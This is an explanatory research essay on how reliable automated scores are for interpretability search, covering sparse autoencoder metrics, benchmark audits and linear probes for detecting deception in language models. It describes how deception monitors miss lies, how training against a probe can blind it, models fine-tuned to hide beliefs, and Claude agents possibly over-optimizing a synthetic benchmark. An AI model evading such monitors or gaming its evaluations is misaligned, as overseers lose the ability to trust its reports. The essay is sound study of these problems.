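*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different method, the reusable holdout. The analyst can use a training set freely but can reach a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms that they are. If they differ, the candidate has overfitted the training set, and Thresholdout gives the analyst a deliberately noisy estimate of the holdout score.

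With n independent random cases in the holdout, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many queries in n, as long as the analyst overfits at most on the order of n² times. A search that keeps finding candidates that look good only on the training set would eventually reach this limit. Some such limit seems unavoidable, since Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

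Both guarantees cover only cases drawn at random from the same source as the test, and neither does anything about the meaning gap.

### Why an exact check survives any amount of search

An exact check has no error, so the candidate with the highest score also has the highest target value, and all of its gain is real. The fact that FunSearch drew a million samples is therefore no reason to doubt its 512-point cap set. A search a hundred times longer might not find a larger set, but it could not replace this one with a smaller one.

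Repeated queries also do no harm, because the cap set evaluator has no hidden sample that a search could overfit. Each score is a fact about the problem itself. The LLM can see every score to full precision, combine high scorers and run on as many parallel islands as the budget allows. The researcher doesn't have to guess when more search would start to make the true result worse, or save a held-out test for the end.

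A rare bug in the evaluator can invalidate the result of a large search. A bug that gives a false high score to one random program in a million would probably go unnoticed in hand testing. A search that tried a million independent random programs would have a 63% chance of triggering it, and a search that builds on high scorers would keep and develop any program that did. Rechecking the winner with a second evaluator would usually expose the mistake.

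## Sparse autoencoder reconstruction and sparsity

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks trained to rewrite a larger language model's internal activity as a short list of active parts. A program can compute two scores for them almost without error. One measures how closely the rewritten activity matches the original, and the other counts the active parts used. Researchers want an autoencoder to list the features that the model really uses, but it can do well on both scores without doing so.

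### What the scores measure

For each token a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in several experiments below, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that the model instead stores each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of these numbers, and that an activation is the sum of the few directions relevant at that point in the text. The directions need not be perpendicular, so the model can store far more than 2,304 features.

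An autoencoder tries to undo the sum in two steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds constants and sets the low results to zero. Its outputs are the latents. There may be tens of thousands of them, and nearly all are zero for any one token.
2. The decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of the original activation.

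Training adjusts the weights to make the approximation close while keeping few latents active. If x is an activation and x̂ its approximation, the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. L0 is the mean number of active latents per activation. Training can't adjust L0 smoothly, so some designs instead penalize L1, the sum of the latent values. Others, such as TopK, keep only the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. Papers often convert MSE into explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect approximation and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

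A related score looks at how well the model still works. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for autoencoders, define loss recovered as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the model's usual error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when the approximation replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace it. If the three errors are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss.

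On a fixed set of activations, these scores are simple arithmetic, so the calculation gap is close to zero. Testing on more text shrinks the sampling gap, although a researcher interested in deception may care about situations that rarely occur in the web text used for these tests. MSE and L0 would be nearly exact checks for someone who only wanted to compress activations. But researchers use the autoencoder to learn what the model represents, so nearly all the trouble comes from the meaning gap.

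### How the wrong features can score better

Karvonen and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each activation its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Limiting the number of latents removes this extreme case but leaves a more realistic one, which researchers call feature absorption. It arises when one feature implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a "pig" feature occurs only alongside a "mammal" feature. Let A be the general feature and B the specific one. Suppose that A occurs alone in 8% of activations, that A and B occur together in 2%, and that both always have strength 1. Two dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

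| Features present | Probability | Active latents, faithful dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.90 | none | none |
| A only | 0.08 | A | "A without B" |
| A and B | 0.02 | A, B | "A with B" |
| **L0** | | **0.12** | **0.10** |

The faithful dictionary uses two latents whenever both features are present, so its L0 is 0.08 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.12. The absorbed dictionary merges the two directions into one latent and never uses more than one at a time. It has the same MSE and a lower L0, so it scores better even though it misrepresents the model. If the directions are perpendicular, an L1 penalty also favors the absorbed dictionary, because its merged latent has the value √2 ≈ 1.41 when both features are present, while the faithful dictionary's two latents sum to 2.

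In practice, the latent a researcher would label "A" does not fire in a fifth of the cases where A is present. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. If A were deception and B deception about money, a monitor based on the "A" latent would miss all deception about money.

The example depends on A and B keeping the same relative strength. If their strengths varied independently, a single merged latent could not reconstruct both exactly, and with enough variation the faithful dictionary would score better.

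A Matryoshka autoencoder can reduce absorption because it is trained to reconstruct the activation using its first few latents alone, then using a larger group, and so on up to the full set. Suppose the first group has only one latent. A latent for A that fires whenever A is present leaves an average squared error of 0.02, because it misses only B. The "A without B" latent leaves 0.04, because it misses both features when they occur together. The faithful latent now has the lower error. The fix is imperfect, because a single latent tilted about 13 degrees from A towards B lowers the error further, to 0.015. Training therefore favors some mixing of the two features, a fault called hedging.

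Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs across more than 200 autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse than others on reconstruction at a given L0, but they did best on five of the suite's eight metrics, including absorption, in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents. A search that ranked designs by MSE and L0 would not have chosen them. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on how far the other metrics can be trusted.

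### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model. Researchers can, however, write such a list themselves, generate artificial activations from it and check which entries an autoencoder finds. (Planting answers in whole models is a separate method.)

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20), and counted a direction as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

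When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of them. BatchTopK, which allocates its active latents across a batch of activations, found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active for every activation, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. An evaluator based only on reconstruction and L0 would have ranked the four designs equally.

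*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768-dimensional activations and about 34 features active at a time. To give absorption many chances to occur, it places 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can occur only if its parent does. The standard task gives the autoencoder 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for real language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

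Two of its scores compare the latents with the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, using the pairing with the best total match, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

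F1 and cosine similarity can give different results. In the absorption example, "A with B" fires exactly when B is present, so its F1 for B is 1, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with B's. "A without B" has exactly A's direction but misses a fifth of the cases where A is present, so its F1 for A is 0.89.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1, which measure feature recovery, despite poor reconstruction. This is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' findings on real models. Matching-pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both measures of feature recovery.

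Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time. It takes the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, then looks for the best fit to what remains. Each choice can therefore reduce the error left by earlier ones, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. To test this explanation, the team kept the same features and varied the length of the activations from 256 to 1,536 numbers, since more directions overlap by chance when activations are shorter. With more overlap, every other design explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. It had used the chance overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

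This is an extremal Goodhart effect in a small experiment. For a simple encoder, better reconstruction is a fair sign of better features, but a more flexible encoder can improve reconstruction in ways the simple one couldn't, without necessarily improving the features. A search that writes its own encoders could look for these ways.

A Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1 of the autoencoders in the study, about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, arguing that a design that fails when features really are directions has little hope on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence, because real features may not all be single directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they correlate. They also warn of "unknown unknowns" that their artificial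 data leaves out.

### Tests against random models and random parts

A test that is easier to run compares the score with what the same method achieves on a baseline that has learned little or nothing. It doesn't need a list of true features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of those models with their weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance, and on the models before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for each token, so a word had no consistent link to its activation.

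Heap and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and automated interpretability, sampling 100 latents from each autoencoder. To measure interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the score measures how good those predictions are.

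In the larger models, trained and random versions often scored similarly, while the control scored near chance on interpretability. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. A random transformer has not learned any concepts, so its high scores reflected something else. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and that random weights largely preserve this structure. A latent that fires on a single word is also easy to describe.

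Heap and colleagues found one difference between the trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is higher when a latent's activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy would make a poor target for a search, because the control that used noise as input also had consistently high entropy.

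This objection mostly doesn't apply to loss recovered. Heap and colleagues note that the metric only makes sense for a trained model, since a random one predicts the next token badly with or without the autoencoder. They find that average scores don't show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained models, but they don't claim that nothing extra is there.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline they froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they froze the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" baseline they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. They trained the autoencoders mainly on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each.

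They report that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders:

| Score | Baseline | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can recognize a concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few latents. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

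The strongest of these results comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training. Two random directions among 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines did noticeably worse. At an L0 of 160, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85%. Their causal editing scores were around 0.6, against 0.72 to 0.74, and only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 on interpretability. I think the experiment is good evidence that these scores can't certify a dictionary, and weaker evidence that training adds nothing.

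Sparse probing is the exception. In one comparison, even a fully frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses the one that fits best. This selection is a small search, so it biases the score upward as any other search would.

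### An audit of SAEBench

The scores that go beyond reconstruction are meant to close the meaning gap, so a search could use them only if they were reliable themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the metrics in SAEBench, which he had helped to build. Besides automated interpretability, sparse probing and the causal editing test, RAVEL, they were:

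- sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets where the default uses 5, and tunes its classifiers more carefully.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears after someone switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted one.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off the N latents that matter most for recognizing one class, then subtracts the average damage to the classifiers for other classes from the damage to the intended one.

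In his simplest test, he scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. The last column below shows how far noise alone should raise the best of 150 scores above the mean, which is about 2.65 standard deviations.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Added by taking the best of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
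| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.056 |

For TPP, a search that proposed the same autoencoder 150 times would appear to improve the score from 0.094 to about 0.150, or nearly 60%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a standard deviation measured from only five runs. Chanin gives a range of 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured standard deviation, which would put the false gain between 0.03 and 0.16. Averaging five scorings of each candidate would cut the false gain by a little more than half. Fixing the random seed would make the score repeatable, but some candidates would still score too high with that seed, and the search would keep them.

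Chanin also trained four quite different autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals during training. TPP with N = 50 or more fell for all four as training continued. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting of N = 10. So a search could raise either score by stopping training early.

To test whether the metrics track real quality, he built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for SynthSAEBench and ran them on 35 trained autoencoders. He then computed the rank correlation between each metric and MCC, which is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation for sparse probing with 16 latents was between +0.49 and +0.87 on tasks that involved features the autoencoder could learn. For TPP at N = 10, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was +0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where autoencoders with higher MCC tended to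 get lower SCR scores.

Chanin included a perfect autoencoder whose directions and activity exactly matched those of the first 4,096 true features. Even at N = 10, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, so a search that maximized SCR would have rejected the perfect autoencoder in favor of one of those.

Mean squared error (MSE) separated the four autoencoders best. Chanin divided the spread between their scores by how much each one's score varied from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for MSE, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Two of the three RAVEL scores had ratios of 1.0 or below, so using them to pick the best autoencoder from one checkpoint is close to chance. Sae-probes was the most reliable of the metrics meant to measure latent quality, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

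A search mostly has to compare similar autoencoders, and the metrics did worse at this. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between variants: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one or five latents, and one RAVEL score. Across the metrics, the average correlation between rankings was +0.44 for the four different autoencoders and +0.08 for the four similar ones.

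MSE and sae-probes also ranked different variants first. On all three seeds, one variant had the best MSE and another had the best sae-probes score with five latents. Both metrics are precise enough to give consistent results across seeds, but at most one of them ranks these two variants correctly by the quality of their features.

The audit also found that sae-probes, the steadiest metric, can miss a broken decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent pointed in some other latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and default sparse probing and automated interpretability didn't noticeably change either, because all three depend only on when latents fire. The noisier metrics dropped, with RAVEL falling from 0.697 to 0.290 and TPP and SCR falling to about zero. Reconstruction would also get worse, since shuffled directions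 can't rebuild the activation, which is a good reason to score both reconstruction and sae-probes.

Adding reconstruction wouldn't detect absorption, though. In the earlier example, a classifier limited to one latent recognizes A with 90% accuracy on a balanced test, because it misses a fifth of the positive cases. With two latents, it can combine "A without B" and "A with B" and reach 100%. An evaluator that combined MSE, L0 and two-latent probing would give the absorbed dictionary perfect reconstruction and probing scores, and a better L0 than the faithful one.

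The audit's training experiments used only one language model, and its test of validity depends on SynthSAEBench resembling real models. SCR's correlation with MCC went from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied how often or how strongly the artificial features fired.

### What happened when coding agents optimized the score

Training and scoring an autoencoder on a language model is slow. Chanin's Gemma autoencoders took 3 to 12 hours each on one high-end GPU, and a single TPP or SCR evaluation took another 20 to 40 minutes. SynthSAEBench suits an automatic search much better because its features are known and an autoencoder for it trains in 15 to 20 minutes.

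*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's creators tried this with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He told Claude to improve performance on the benchmark and left it running overnight, which raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from him, F1 reached 0.97, matching the supervised probes. Along the way, Claude found a dictionary-learning paper from 2010, turned its algorithm into an encoder and combined it with the Matryoshka design.

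Bart Bussmann, who had helped develop Matryoshka autoencoders, replied that his own group of Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task two weeks earlier by a different method, which tests whether removing each active latent would hurt the reconstruction. The supervised probes' score was evidently not an upper limit. The method may have scored higher because it takes account of the other active latents, while a probe detects each feature from the activation alone.

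The agents almost certainly found better ways to detect the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench, and their gains are unlikely to be the kind of luck seen with TPP. F1 on this benchmark compares latents with known features on unlimited fresh data, and it varies little between random seeds. However, a reader pointed out that MCC remained well below 1, so latents that fired at the right times still had the wrong directions.

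Whether the improvements would carry over to language models is much less clear. In the discussion under *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the author said he suspected many of the high scores came from Claude "over-optimizing for this specific synthetic model". He had not yet tested the new design on a language model, and planned to build a range of artificial models with different properties first. The worry is reasonable, since TopK went from finding 99.9% of the features to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often each feature occurred.

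Interest in such searches is growing, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) benchmarks AI agents on autoencoder research. Testing on a range of artificial models would protect the searches against overfitting one set of frequencies and correlations, especially if the evaluator drew a new model for each round. Someone would still have to choose the range without knowing where real language models fall within it. The only way to find out is to test the winning design on a language model, using the metrics that Chanin audited.

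## Probe accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations a language model produces while processing it. Researchers can use probes to grade autoencoders, but many want to use them directly, for instance to flag replies in which a model knowingly deceives a user. Probes suit an automatic search because they train quickly and a program can count their mistakes.

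### What the scores measure

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, and leave the language model unchanged. The probe flags a text if its output passes a threshold.

Suppose a deception probe gives three deceptive replies the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest replies the values 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The usual measures describe this probe quite differently:

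- Accuracy is the share of replies classified correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe misses one lie and flags one honest reply, so it gets five of seven right, or 71%.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random deceptive reply gets a higher value than a random honest one. This holds for 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.
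- Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of lies caught when the threshold allows only a set share of false alarms. If the researcher allows none, the probe catches one lie in three.

Accuracy is misleading when deception is rare. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a program that always answers "honest" is 99.9% accurate. Many papers therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deceptive replies classified correctly and the share of honest replies classified correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

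A monitor on a busy service mainly needs high recall at a low false-positive rate, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior by AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the 1% figures held for a service with a million replies a day, 1,000 of them deceptive, the probe would catch 189 of the deceptive replies each day and falsely flag about 10,000 others.

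The transcripts came from Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state, and its high AUROC must reflect something in the text.

### Three claims a high score might support

A developer who sees a high probe score might conclude any of the following:

1. The activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, so it is decodable.
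2. The model uses the information to produce its output.
3. The probe will detect the behavior in new situations.

Probe accuracy comes close to an exact check only for decodability, and only on the labelled set. Anyone can verify the accuracy by applying the probe's weights to the same activations and counting the correct answers.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples can mean very little. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations can perfectly separate almost any 2,305 examples, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore train a probe on part of the labelled set and score it on the rest.

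### When the probe learns the task itself

High accuracy on a held-out test doesn't show whether the activations distinguish the categories or the probe learned to do so itself. For example, a researcher might test whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. Activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, so a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Suppose her test has 100 examples, and every word in them appeared in training. Ninety are words with only one possible part of speech. The other ten are all "run", used seven times as a verb and three times as a noun. A probe that has memorized "run" as a verb scores 97%, though it uses only the word's identity from the activations.

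Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect when a probe memorizes words. They train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The language model's representations should not encode these labels, so a probe should do well only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

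In the example, the memorized table would score 100% on the control task, so its selectivity would be −3 points. A probe that detected only grammar would score 100% on the real task and, if there were many words, about 50% on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
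| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy hardly separates the three, and it can reverse the ranking that selectivity gives. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A search over layers would therefore choose a different one depending on which score it used.

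Selectivity can also be misleading, because it assumes that a good control score comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a technique that extracts parts of speech by prompting the model. The technique scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks also work best for properties of single words. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), finds it less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences.

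Researchers have since adapted the idea to other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into a run without that reasoning. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

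### Information the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Belinkov points out that the language model plays no further part once it has supplied the activations, so a probe's accuracy can't show whether the model relies on that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and observe the model's output.

Belinkov reviews experiments with varying results. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and removed the directions the probes found. Some properties that probes decoded well mattered little to the model's predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations using a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the model did better on examples that tested agreement.

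Optimizing a probe for accuracy can select a direction that has no effect on the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes, which only minimize prediction error, with ridge probes, which also keep the weights small. It changed activations along each probe's direction and measured how far the output remained from the intended one. In Llama-2-7B, this intervention loss was 13.7 for the least-squares probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 for the best ridge probe.

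A held-out test would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B. The least-squares probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's stayed below 0.3. But in a second testbed, based on a hidden Markov model (a random process with known hidden states), the least-squares probe's error on new examples was about one-eleventh of the ridge probe's. A search scored on held-out accuracy would therefore have chosen the least-squares probe, even though changing activations along its direction still had virtually no effect.

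*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A search could use this kind of intervention as its evaluator, but the result would show only that a direction affects the output on the prompts tested.

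### Labels for something nobody can observe

Linguists can mostly agree on which words are verbs. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends, and nobody can observe either. Researchers therefore use substitutes:

| Method | A reply counts as deceptive if | What the label may capture instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct the model | the prompt asked for deception | role-play, or the wording of the prompt |
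| Compare contexts | the model answers wrongly here but correctly elsewhere | a changed belief, or an instruction the model followed |
| Train a model to hide something | the model denies the hidden fact | a reflex with no belief behind it |
| Read the model's reasoning | the reasoning states a plan to deceive | only the deception that the model spells out |

Many datasets combine these methods. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a rule from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. Under this rule, a reply is a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right.

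Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be following a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president, described its own posture and gaze between lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

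The labels can also be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a model without the usual refusals to check one Liars' Bench dataset, in which models answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Where it is right, some of the "lies" are true answers, and a perfect detector would lose points for classifying them as honest.

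Cooney and colleagues also describe a deeper circularity. To show that a test model is lying, a researcher must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method already detects.

### From one kind of lie to another

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how such a probe works:

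1. The researchers take simple factual statements and feed each one to the model as though the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
2. They discard the last five tokens, so the probe can't use the truth or falsehood of the finished statement.
3. They train a logistic regression on the remaining activations to tell which instruction the model received.

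The probe transferred surprisingly well given that its training set contains no real deception. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, though the probe also flagged some honest replies.

The main recall figure was less reliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, set the threshold using 1,000 ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the original probe's code had set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across ordinary replies, although the probe scores a reply by its average over tokens. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. A researcher could find this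 calculation gap only by comparing the code with the described method.

Transfer has been the larger problem. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored highest (0.984) where a prompt explicitly told the model to lie and lowest (0.374) on a dataset about lying under pressure, where it tended to rank the lies as more honest than the honest replies. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the labels were decodable on almost every dataset, even though the direction learned from one instruction often didn't transfer.

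Choosing a better instruction for the training data raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of a set of targeted instructions separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues present 0.797 as a ceiling because they chose each dataset's instruction after seeing its test score, so part of the gain may be luck, which large searches amplify. They recommend that developers define the kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it.

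*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three targets, compared with 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 for probes trained on those targets. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that even with the best layer chosen for each new dataset, probes fell short of those trained on the same kind of data by 0.336 and 0.425 in two models.

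A high score on the training distribution can come from a shortcut. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examined a Liars' Bench dataset in which 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A search scored on that dataset could do very well by finding better detectors of denial rather than of lying.

Even perfect transfer can be hard to interpret. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, where it reached an AUROC of 1.000 at its best layers. Each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognize. Probes for harmful requests have a related weakness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one scored 99.6% on the dataset it was trained for but 29.5% on HarmBench,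 another collection of such requests.

In one of the more demanding tests, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept examples whose written reasoning showed that belief. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained ones. A new probe, which uses the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An LLM judge that could read the reasoning scored 0.82, although selecting the examples by their reasoning favored the judge.

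The older probe's AUROC on the trained lies was still 0.75, so it retained some ability to rank them, but the threshold set on ordinary replies no longer worked. On prompted lies, detection improved with model capability across 31 models. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but they consider high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs well out of reach. Searching over training recipes would add another risk, because optimizing a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative.

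### Contrast-consistent search

Labels cause much of this trouble, so a score that needs none is attractive. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to find what a model knows using only the logic of yes and no:

1. Turn each question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
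2. Record the activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and minimize the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

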